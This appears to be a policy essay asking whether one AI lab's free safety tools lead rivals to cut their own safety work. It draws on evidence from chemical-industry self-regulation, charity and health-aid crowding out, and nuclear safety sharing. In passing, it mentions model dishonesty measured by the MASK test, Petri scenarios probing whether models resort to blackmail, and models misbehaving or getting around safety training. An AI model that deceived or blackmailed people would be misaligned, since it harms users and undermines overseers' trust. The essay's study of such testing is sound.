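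Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's model with pairs of people in a laboratory. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower when people decided in turn, as the model predicts. But those who went first didn't gain the predicted advantage. According to an earlier version of the paper, this was because some of those who went second punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves, and those who went first gave more than they otherwise would have.

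This willingness to punish makes a threat to refuse help somewhat more believable than the rescue game suggests. A provider's managers might resent doing safety work that a competitor neglected, and the competitor might expect this resentment. But the subjects stood to lose little by punishing. A lab that believed refusing could lead to a catastrophe would have much more reason to help despite its resentment.

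### Promising help and giving it once

A provider can create the Samaritan's dilemma by promising to fill whatever gaps appear, because that promise affects the laggard's decision about all of them. A single gift, such as a published filter that closes one gap, doesn't create the dilemma because the laggard still has to decide about the next gap with no assurance of help.

Suppose four gaps like the one in the rescue game appear over the next few years. If the provider fills the first as a one-off gift, it spends 6, and the laggard spends 12 filling the other three. If the provider promises to fill every gap and the laggard believes it, the laggard fills none and the provider spends 24.

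An exaggerated promise is worse. Suppose the provider can in fact fill only two of the four gaps. It pays 12 for those, and each lab loses 10 on each of the other two. The laggard loses 20 in total, more than the 16 it would have paid to fill all four gaps itself. It would have filled them if it had known that the chance of rescue was 50 percent, below the 60 percent cutoff. The provider can prevent this mistake by being specific about what it will and won't do.

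Repeated gifts can lead a rival to expect more help even if no one has promised it. A lagging lab that has received a new free filter with each generation of models may not budget for the next one. Because the effect depends on what the lab's managers expect, an outsider should check whether they are planning for faults that no free tool covers yet.

### Can a provider fill a gap inside a rival's company?

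In the rescue game, the provider can fill the laggard's gap while the laggard does nothing. An AI company can rarely do this for a rival, because the rival still has to make a published safeguard work in its own product, and some gaps have no published remedy.

| Gap at the laggard | What the provider can do | What the laggard still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No test for a known danger | Publish a test | Run it before release and act on the result |
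| No filter for harmful requests | Publish a filter | Install it and keep it up to date |
| A trained model that is easy to steal | Publish security software and advice | Control which people and machines can reach the model |
| AI agents that misbehave inside the company | Publish ways of monitoring agents | Notice the problem and stop the agents |
| A release date that leaves no time for tests | Criticize it | Move the date |

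The lab providing help may not know that a gap exists, because a model used only by the laggard's own staff can be dangerous for months without an outsider hearing of it. And after the Hugging Face break-in, no rival could have paused OpenAI's training.

Because of these limits, the laggard still has much to fear. If the provider could close only three in ten of the gaps that worry the laggard, the chance of rescue would be at most 30 percent, even if the provider were certain to try. A laggard that understood this and stood to lose 10 from each gap would fill the gaps itself. The dilemma should therefore affect ready-made goods such as filters much more than security or release decisions.

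A provider can directly protect the people whom the laggard's system might harm. For example, it can help software companies fix weaknesses before criminals use the laggard's model to exploit them. Because this help doesn't require the laggard's cooperation, the laggard may rely on it more confidently. But the help covers only some dangers, and a laggard that overestimates its coverage may take too little care with the rest.

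### Credit and blame across an industry

Outside pressure on a lagging lab depends on what regulators and customers believe about it, and a rival's free safety work can change those beliefs even if the lagging lab never uses it. When outsiders can't tell firms apart, they judge each firm by the industry as a whole. One firm's failure can then hurt the whole industry, as nuclear operators learned after Three Mile Island. Lenox (2004) makes the same point about environmental harm in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Outsiders can likewise credit the whole industry for one firm's safety work.

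Suppose three labs have a 1, 3 and 8 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident. A regulator who can see only the average, 4 percent, plans to impose strict rules on all three if it stays above 3.5 percent. The first lab then publishes a safety tool that halves the risk at the first two labs, but the third never installs it. The average falls to 3.3 percent, and the regulator drops the plan. The most dangerous lab avoids the rules even though its risk is still 8 percent.

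Some groups can distinguish careful firms from laggards more easily than others can. Employees can see whether their company acts on a bad test result, and a large customer can run its own tests. Voters, small customers and most investors must rely on public signs, such as a company's membership of an industry body or its use of a well-known tool. A gift of safety work should therefore protect a laggard more from these groups' pressure than from pressure by its own staff.

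### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The best-studied example of such cover comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

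The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, and the association held workshops where companies could learn from one another. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the program didn't require outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

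King and Lenox thought that pressure from other members of the program, new norms and free advice might help the worst polluters improve most. But they also thought the program might act as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike, so that poor performers could join for protection and then relax. A member accused of negligence after an accident could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Some managers of socially responsible investment funds were already rewarding companies for adopting standards of this kind.

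The study used emissions data that American law requires plants to report. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990. The study gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large companies and well-known ones, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no significant effect when they used a stricter method that removes lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the program did harm. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

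Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized both estimates. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the program look worse than it was. The stricter method relied on the few plants whose membership changed. Some of the output data were also very poor. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

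To account for which companies chose to join, they predicted a company's membership from facts about its *other* plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, for instance, but wouldn't directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline.

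These two studies are strong evidence that a voluntary program without outside checks can fail, and some evidence that it can backfire. They are weaker evidence of why, because neither measured how much pressure members escaped. Members might have polluted more for another reason, such as managers putting their effort into paperwork.

Responsible Care also differs from a free AI tool in an important way, because it gave each member a label, which a lab doesn't get by quietly downloading a testing program. But King and Lenox suggest that companies with a lot at stake, such as DuPont, might have used the program to pass their own technology to weaker performers. A provider that shares safety work through an industry body is doing much the same, and the laggard gets both the help and the membership.

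### Voluntary action and support for regulation

Companies can also use voluntary action to reduce demand for new laws. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm, a group of activists and a regulator. When the regulator might act, the firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, and the activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), says companies that regulate themselves aim to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are already solving the problem.

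Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary environmental programs reduce support for government regulation. They ran separate experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is important because one might expect people who follow the subject closely to be harder to satisfy. However, the experiments measured what people wanted, and a law can still pass after support for it falls.

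Voluntary action weakened support for a law most when every company in an industry took part. A laggard that would never have paid to build a safety test may be willing to run a free one, and it may be the last company missing from a voluntary effort. The provider of the free test may then bring about the full participation that most weakens support for a law.

Weakening the pressure on a rival could cancel the benefit of helping it. In the earlier example of a laggard with 100 to spend, a gift of 10 raises its total safety work from 20 to 22. If there is also a 50 percent chance of a law that would add another 10 units, and the gift lowers that chance to 30 percent, expected safety work falls by 2 units, which cancels the gain. If the gift lowers the chance only to 45 percent, the loss is 0.5 units and most of the gain remains. When a law was already unlikely, the gift can do little harm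 by making it less likely.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more like the programs in these experiments than a free tool is, because it is a public commitment by several large firms. If voters respond to it as Malhotra and colleagues' subjects did, it could affect the politics of AI regulation much more than any one published method would.

### Safetywashing

Critics of AI companies use *safetywashing*, modeled on "greenwashing", to mean presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little to reduce danger. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied the term to safety tests. They combined models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety test scores followed it. On many of the safety tests, more capable models scored better.

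A provider that gives away a safety test whose scores rise with capability gives the laggard a way to look safer without doing safety work. Suppose the laggard releases a larger model and its score rises from 60 to 75, when the increase in capability alone would predict 74. At most 1 of the 15 points is likely to reflect safety work, but the laggard can claim all 15 in a press release. The provider can guard against this by checking whether scores rise with capability alone before it publishes a test.

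Companies rely on other people's tests when they describe their own standards. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk management framework that used MASK, a public test of honesty developed by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. MASK measures how often a model under pressure makes statements that contradict its own beliefs. Under the framework, xAI could release a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time.

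xAI got a measurable safety standard from MASK without building a test, and a reader who didn't look closely might have found that reassuring. But the test and the threshold were public, so anyone could see that a model might lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass. Without MASK, xAI might have published a vaguer promise that was harder to criticize. The framework doesn't show whether xAI would have done more safety work of its own if no free test had existed.

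Companies get vaguer credit from belonging to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, because membership shows that a company takes part in joint safety work but not how carefully it treats its own models. A lagging company that cites its membership when asked about a particular failure is using it to deflect the question, unlike one that answers with its own test results and what it changed because of them.

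### When a leader makes a laggard easier to criticize

A lab that visibly leads on safety can also increase the pressure on a laggard. Once the leader releases a free filter, the laggard can no longer say that it needs a year to build one, and a journalist can ask why it hasn't installed one that its competitors already use. A free tool also makes regulation easier to comply with, so a laggard would find it harder to oppose a rule that every lab must run a published test.

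The chemical industry's Responsible Care program provides weak evidence of this. The industry as a whole improved faster after the program began, but members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from companies that hadn't joined. King and Lenox suggest, as one interpretation, that the program may have drawn attention to those companies. If so, it relieved pressure on poor performers among its members and increased it on nonmembers. But other changes around 1990 could have had the same effect.

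Whether a gift weakens or strengthens the pressure on a rival depends largely on whether outsiders can see how each company behaves. In the earlier example of the three labs, a regulator who can see each lab separately learns that the tool has cut the first lab's risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while the third lab's is still 8 percent. The third lab is now much easier to criticize, because it has gone from eight times as dangerous as the first to sixteen times and hasn't used a free remedy. Ratings that grade AI companies individually can help outsiders see such differences, and so can a provider that requires the results to be published as a condition of its support.

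The later history of Responsible Care supports this view. After Lenox presented further research on the program, an industry spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes, and that the industry had added a compulsory security program with outside verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the program. Critics could thus use figures on individual companies to restore some of the pressure that the shared label had removed.

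King also wrote that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check on members. The nuclear operators' institute had both advantages because it inspected plants and could give its findings to a government regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down as a result.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions every year. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs still choose much of what they publish about their safety work, so a critic who wants to know whether a laggard uses a free tool, and what it does with the results, may have little evidence beyond the laggard's own account.

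## What crowding-out studies in other fields measured

Charities and governments publish accounts, so economists can measure how much people cut their own spending on something when somebody else pays for it. Their estimates range from no cut to slightly more than a dollar for each dollar the other party spends. An estimate is evidence about AI labs only if the people studied were in a similar position to a lab that receives a rival's help, and most were not.

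### Government grants and private donations

In *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled existing studies of whether private donors give less to a charity, such as a food bank, when the government gives it money. About two thirds of the estimates were negative, meaning that donations were lower where government support was higher, and the rest were positive. The average depended heavily on the research method. An extra $1 of government support came with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in studies of real donations.

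The experiments usually give participants some money to divide between themselves and a good cause or another person. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review of the evidence, describes one in which the donor starts with $18 and the recipient with $2. In another version, the donor starts with $15 and the recipient with $5, as if a government had already moved $3 from one to the other. A donor who cares only about how much each person ends up with, and who would have given at least $3 in the first version, should give exactly $3 less in the second.

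De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, estimate the 64-cent average fairly precisely, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. But they explain that experiments create unusually good conditions for crowding out, because each participant is one of only a few donors and knows exactly how much the "government" has contributed. Real donors know very little about a charity's public funding.

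A lagging AI lab resembles the participants in both respects, since it has few competitors and can see what a published tool does. That is a reason to take the 64 cents seriously even though real donors behave differently. In the experiments, however, the $3 comes from the donor, whereas a lab that shares its safety work takes nothing from the laggard. Other things being equal, the figure is therefore probably too high for labs.

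Studies of real donations have the opposite problem. James Andreoni describes it in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. After a natural disaster, donors and governments both want to give more to the Red Cross, so donations and grants rise together. A researcher who compares the two may miss the donations that the grants displaced.

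This may affect another large review, Jiahuan Lu's *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* (2016). It covers 60 studies with 637 estimates and finds a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.06 between grants and donations. A correlation measures how closely two amounts move together, so it doesn't give the displacement rate, which is how many cents donations fall when grants rise by a dollar. De Wit and Bekkers's review appeared online within weeks of Lu's and covers the same research field, so the two reviews don't independently confirm each other.

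### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and the economist Abigail Payne looked for the cause of crowding out within the charities. Their studies of individual charities, which try to correct for the Red Cross problem, find much more crowding out than the reviews do.

| Charities studied | Fall in private giving for each $1 of grants | Share of the fall due to changes in fundraising |
|---|---|---|
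| More than 8,000 in the United States | About 75 cents | 70% |
| More than 13,000 in Canada, over more than 15 years | Close to $1 | 64% |

Most of the fall in American giving therefore happened because charities put less effort into raising money. Many charities set an annual funding target and more or less stop asking once they reach it. A grant gets them there sooner, so donors give less because nobody has asked them, not because they have become less generous. In Canada, people who gave directly gave more after a grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. The loss in individual giving there came from fundraising events such as gala dinners.

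A lagging lab's safety team may behave like one of these charities, though this is conjecture because none of these studies looked at departments inside companies. For example, the team might plan to ask for ten engineers to build a testing program. If a rival then publishes one, the head of safety might ask for only four engineers to run it, and the executives might agree. The executives would have cut nothing and might honestly say that they had never turned down a request from the safety team, so the displacement would show up only in what the team requested.

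If the conjecture is right, displacement depends partly on whether the safety team has other work it wants to do. A team with plenty of other work would still ask for ten engineers and put six of them on it. The evidence about fundraising is mixed, though. De Wit and colleagues report that German charities that lost government money found it increasingly hard to raise income, and did not make up the loss by asking more often.

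The best comparison comes from Britain, where Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application, but sometimes a charity got a grant while another with a similar or better score didn't. Comparing how the incomes of these charities changed is a fairer test than comparing grant winners with charities that never applied. The grants did not fully displace other income and may have attracted more of it. Andreoni says this was clearest among charities with incomes below £1 million a year, although IZA World of Labor describes the charities that gained as medium-sized.

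These charities had usually applied for money to do something new that extended their existing work. The grants therefore complemented what donors were already funding, which may explain why donors didn't withdraw. Applying for a grant also shows more interest than a lagging lab shows by downloading a free tool.

Publicity may increase displacement. In US states that spent lottery revenue on education, donations to education fell by 8 percent compared with other states, and IZA World of Labor attributes part of the fall to advertisements about where the lottery money went. Donors who hear that a cause has plenty of money may conclude that it doesn't need theirs. An executive who reads that a rival has "solved" a testing problem could likewise conclude that their own lab doesn't need to fund work on it.

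Donors may also switch causes. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, by De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, compared 19 countries and found no link between public spending and the amounts people gave. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people donated to the environment, international aid and culture. A rival lab that moved its testers to another safety problem would be doing something similar. The countries differ in many other ways, though, and generous societies may have both higher public spending and more donors.

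### Health aid to governments

Health aid is a much closer match. A donor thinks a poor country's government spends too little on health and gives it money to make up the difference. The government then sets its own health budget, knowing about the aid. As with a provider's gift, the money comes from the giver, not from a tax on the recipient.

*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) covers 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. It relates each country's domestic health spending to the aid it received, controlling for national income, government size, HIV and debt relief. For every $1 of health aid to a government, the government's own health spending fell by between 43 cents and $1.14.

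The estimates vary widely mainly because of differences in statistical method. The estimates of 43 and 46 cents, from two different databases, use a model that includes each country's earlier spending, and such models tend to understate the effect. Correcting for this raises the estimates to $1.01 and $1.14. At 43 cents, a donor has to give about $1.75 to raise a country's health spending by $1, while at $1.01 or more, aid would not raise it at all.

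These data can check the earlier budget rule, in which the displacement rate is 1 minus the share of extra money that goes to the cause. Lu and colleagues estimate that governments put 2 to 6 percent of an increase in their total spending into health, so the rule predicts that each dollar of aid displaces 94 to 98 cents of a government's own health spending. The uncorrected estimates are about half of that, while the corrected ones are close to it, given their margins of error.

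Perhaps governments first treat health aid as money for health and, over the years, come to treat it as part of their general income. A laggard might likewise keep its safety staff when a free tool arrives but replace fewer of them as they leave. If the hypothetical laggard with 20 safety engineers received a program worth ten engineer-years, it would drop 4.6 engineer-years of its own work at a rate of 0.46 and about ten at a rate of 1.01.

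According to Lu and colleagues, finance ministries made the cuts, and health ministries seldom had the power to resist them. At the American charities, by contrast, the people seeking the money asked for less. Either could happen at an AI lab, but the evidence would differ. If executives made the cut, there would be a refused request or a reduced budget, and a safety team that objected could tell an outsider about it.

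Health aid to organizations outside government had the opposite association. Each $1 came with 58 cents to $1.72 of extra domestic government spending on health. For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent would be paying independent researchers or evaluators instead of helping the laggard directly. Lu and colleagues could not say how such aid would make governments spend more, and the aid and the spending might both have risen for a shared reason, such as a public campaign against a disease. The finding is a good reason to study outside funding further, but it is weak evidence that a provider could raise a laggard's spending this way.

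### How reliable the health figures are

The data behind these estimates are poor. More than a third of the World Health Organization's figures on government health spending were missing, and Lu and colleagues had to estimate them. The two databases often disagreed about the same country. The team also calculated domestic spending by subtracting aid from total government health spending, so if the records overstated a country's aid by $1 million, its domestic spending would look $1 million too low, and the error would resemble displacement. The team chose a statistical method meant to reduce this bias.

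In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid published a reanalysis arguing that a few unusual data points had produced Lu and colleagues' result. They withdrew it the next month, explaining in *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid 2012) that their table came from a model that did not allow for lasting differences between countries, although the reanalysis said it did. With the intended model, they found an effect similar in size and significance to the original one.

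Batniji and Bendavid's later argument, in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), has held up better. They point out that the average hides large differences between countries. As aid rose, some countries cut their own health spending, some didn't change it, and some raised it. They also cite a study by Farag and colleagues that found a loss of only 14 cents per dollar in low-income countries, and detailed research in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggesting that governments there increased their HIV spending when donors did.

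Batniji and Bendavid suggest, as an idea for others to test, that governments may displace less aid when the aid extends an existing program than when it pays for something they already fund. That would fit the British lottery grants. Money given for a cause also tends to stay with that cause more than the budget rule implies. Batniji and Bendavid report that American states and local governments displaced from 10 to 75 cents of each dollar they received from a higher level of government.

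Patenaude (2019), in *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment*, says that much of the earlier work used methods that can't easily separate cause from effect. For example, countries with falling health budgets may attract more aid, which would look like aid displacing domestic spending. But *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026) found the same basic association, with lower domestic health spending where more aid passed through government budgets.

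Nobody knows whether governments restore their own spending when the aid stops. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), a reply from members of Lu's team, lists this among the open questions. The answer would matter a great deal for AI safety tools, which need updates as models change. A lagging lab that has let its testing team go might not rebuild it when the provider stops maintaining the tools, and would then be worse off than if it had never received them.

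Displacement may also do more harm at an AI lab than in a health ministry. A finance ministry that moves money out of health might spend it on schools or clean water. Batniji and Bendavid cite one analysis in which displaced aid did as well as aid that stayed in its sector on growth, spending on the poor and infant deaths. An AI lab that moves engineers out of safety will probably assign them to its product. If that makes the product more capable and more dangerous, a displacement rate of 0.5 understates the loss of safety.

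### Subsidies for company research

Unlike governments and donors, AI labs usually have to make a profit. The best evidence on how companies respond to help comes from public subsidies for research and development. If a government pays part of a company's research costs, the company may use the money for a project it would have paid for anyway.

Panagiotis Dimos and Geoff Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, pooled 52 studies of individual companies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private research spending, but they also found no substantial increase in that spending. On average, subsidized companies seem to have spent about as much of their own money on research as they would have without the subsidy, so the subsidy added to total research spending.

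This is encouraging for a provider, but a subsidized company still does research because it expects to profit from it, so the result applies best to safety work that also improves the laggard's product. Many subsidies also require the company to pay part of the cost of a named project, which a published tool does not. The main weakness is that companies choose whether to apply and officials choose among them, so the winners may be firms that were about to spend more on research anyway.

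### Whether companies copy a competitor's good conduct

Unlike the evidence so far, *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Cao, Liang and Zhan, is about competitors. It studied whether companies follow when a competitor commits to better social or environmental conduct. This is hard to measure because companies in the same market often change together without copying each other, for example because of a new law.

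They got around this by using nearly tied shareholder votes. In May 2010, for example, shareholders of the energy company IDACORP passed a proposal to reduce greenhouse gas emissions with 51.2 percent of the vote. A company where a similar proposal gets 49.9 percent should be much the same in other respects, so chance largely decides which of the two does more. The researchers then looked at companies that sold similar products and whose shareholders had not voted on such a proposal.

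The 2017 version of the study covers more than 3,000 such American companies from 1997 to 2011. In the year after a company narrowly passed a proposal, its competitors' social responsibility ratings were 0.16 points higher than those of companies whose competitor had narrowly rejected one. The difference is 30 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. The effect was stronger when the companies' products were more alike and when more financial analysts covered the company. It didn't appear among companies in unrelated markets or after votes on other subjects, which makes a coincidence less likely.

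Competitors tended to improve in the area the vote had been about, so a company's commitment on emissions led to more environmental activity by its competitors. But they mostly started voluntary initiatives rather than reducing the problems the rating company had counted against them. A lagging AI lab that copied a leader in this way might publish a new safety policy without fixing the faults in its models. The ratings are based on analysts' judgments of public information, so they are weak evidence of how much a company spent or how much harm it prevented.

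The researchers' explanation changed between versions. In 2017 they inferred that competitors were mostly following the herd, since competitors' share prices did worse around a narrow win. The abstract of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, as published in 2019, describes the copying as a strategic response to competition. Share prices fell most at companies that would find it hard to catch up. If AI labs responded similarly, a lab far behind on safety would lose the most by following.

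For an AI provider, this supports the earlier evidence that rivals sometimes match a competitor's restraint. It doesn't show how rivals would respond to free help, because the company whose shareholders passed the proposal gave its competitors nothing.

### American help with nuclear safety

The United States has several times considered giving safety technology to a country it saw as a rival or did not fully trust. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Americans are safer too if a rival's general or a terrorist can't fire a stolen weapon, so the United States shared the danger and had the same reason to help that AI labs have.

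In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States declined to share the technology with China in the 1990s and withheld it from Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent nearly $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including training, helicopters and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

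Ding argues that the complexity of the technology helps explain the difference. In 1962 a general description was useful on its own. Later safety systems were built deep into the weapon, so explaining them properly required scientists to work together closely and could reveal how American weapons worked. Such exchanges were easier where the scientists already trusted one another, as American and Russian weapons scientists came to do in the 1990s.

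American officials worried mainly about giving away secrets and about their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable its weapons. An AI lab that is behind might be equally suspicious of security software from a competitor.

A fear closer to moral hazard was that helping a new nuclear power make its arsenal safer would reward it for building the weapons and encourage others to build them. Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou weighed that danger against the benefit of safer arsenals in a formal model in 1996. Another argument concerns risk compensation, since a reliable lock makes it less dangerous to keep a weapon assembled and close to the front. Neither argument shows how large the effect was.

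Later events don't settle the question. The Soviet Union fitted locks, but it might have done so without the American hint. Pakistan says it has built its own code locks. Its arsenal has also grown several times over since 2001, and in 2011 it tested a short-range nuclear missile meant for the battlefield, a riskier kind of weapon to deploy. Both developments are consistent with risk compensation, but Pakistan's rivalry with India explains them at least as well. Researchers can't separate the two explanations because there are so few cases and no comparable country was refused all help.

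The question of displacement arose in Russia, where the United States began paying in the 1990s for better security at sites that stored Russian warheads and nuclear material. American auditors repeatedly asked whether Russia would pay to maintain the equipment once American funding stopped. Most of this cooperation ended in 2014, as relations between the two governments collapsed.

Rivalry has also derailed official nuclear security work between the US and China, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit (NTI, 2026). The two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, and experts from both met there in July 2026 to keep an unofficial conversation going. Help that depends on continuing contact can therefore stop when competition gets worse, which may be when the recipient's safety matters most. A published method, like the 1962 description of the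 locks, stays available even if contact ends.

### Which cases are most like AI labs

The ranking below is a judgment based mostly on whether the helper and the recipient are rivals, and then on whether the recipient decides how much of its own work to drop. The measurements are weakest for the cases most like AI labs, and the most precise figure comes from the least similar case. All the figures concern crowding out or imitation, so none would show whether risk compensation occurred.

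| Case, from most to least similar | What resembles an AI lab helping a rival | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear safety help | A rival shares safety technology because an accident could hurt both sides | States, not companies; very few cases | No measured displacement; sharing depended on secrecy and trust |
| Health aid to governments | The giver uses its own money to make up for underspending, and the recipient then sets its budget | The two aren't competitors, and displaced money may do good elsewhere | Own spending falls by 43 cents to $1.14 per $1, with one lower estimate of 14 cents |
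| Subsidies for company research | The recipient is a company that decides its own research spending | The work is profitable, and the subsidy often has conditions | No crowding out on average, and no substantial increase |
| Competitors of companies that narrowly pass a social proposal | Companies respond to a direct competitor | Nobody gives anything away, and the outcome is a rating | Ratings rise by 30 percent of a standard deviation |
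| Grants to charities | Outside support may lead the recipient to seek less money | Private donors, not the recipient, provide the money that falls | From about 75 cents to $1 less per $1 in North America to possible crowding in in Britain |
| Laboratory giving experiments | Few contributors, who know exactly what others gave | Individuals, small sums, and a "tax" on the person who gives | 64 cents less per $1 |

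## What AI developers' records show

No published study estimates how much one AI lab's free safety work reduces the safety work its rivals do. Labs don't publish how much they did before and after a rival released something for free. Anyone can download a published tool, so there is also no comparison group of labs without access to it. The available evidence consists of partial disclosures, reports of who used which tool, written policies and grades from outside reviewers. Most of it covers what labs promise and publish, with very little on how much safety work they do.

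### What labs disclose about their safety work

No major lab appears to publish how much it spends on safety each year, how many people it employs to work on safety or what share of its computing power goes to safety. One reason is commercial sensitivity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing and training information as examples of facts that are relevant to safety but too sensitive to publish.

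OpenAI has come closest to giving a figure. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, later claimed that the company hadn't kept the promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing a pledge of at least 20 percent for safety in general. That pledge is easier to meet because a lab can count work it needs anyway, such as filtering its chatbot's answers. Without usage figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept either pledge.

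Much of what is known about the other developers comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. The table also includes the sums that Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and OpenAI have announced for outside work.

| Developer | What is public about its safety resources |
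|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation; its partner Accenture expects to invest as much |
| OpenAI | A disputed promise of 20 percent of computing power; $7.5 million for independent alignment research |
| Google DeepMind | Research papers and a safety framework, but no budget |
| Meta | A safety framework, and rewards for people who report faults, including ones that could lead to a catastrophe |
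| xAI | The Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Alibaba | A safety team for its Qwen models and a company security team, with no sizes given |
| DeepSeek | No published safety framework |

Even dollar figures aren't enough to identify displacement. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its $7.5 million came on top of its own alignment research or replaced some of it.

Staff numbers for the whole field are also weak evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. If the true ratio is close to one in a hundred, many lagging labs have little safety work to drop, which limits how much another lab's free work can displace. But the estimate is rough and depends heavily on who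 counts as a safety worker.

Research papers are easier to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. A count like this can't distinguish a lab that stops doing safety research from one that stops publishing it. It also leaves out the labs that lag behind these three, whose output matters most to the question of whether rivals do less.

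Growth hides displacement too, because a safety team that grows every year might have grown faster without free tools.

### Free tools in other developers' hands

Petri, Anthropic's free testing program, could replace much of a rival's testing labor. According to Anthropic, a researcher using Petri or testing by hand starts by choosing a hypothesis, such as whether models will resort to blackmail, and designing scenarios. A researcher testing by hand then has four more stages to complete, including building simulated tools and documents, running the model and reading the transcripts. Petri automates these stages, so a lab that already had people doing them could reassign those people.

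Most documented users of Petri are not Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since then. In 2025, Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models with the auditing agents that led to Petri, but that doesn't mean OpenAI adopted the agents for its own releases.

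That exercise was part of an exchange in which the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI found that Claude models did less well at resisting some attempts to get around their safety training. Both companies already tested their own models, so the exchange almost certainly added tests that neither would otherwise have run, which makes it the best example of a complement between close rivals. It is less clear that the tests led to repairs. Both companies said their next models had improved, but those models came out so soon afterwards that most of the improvement may already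 have been under way.

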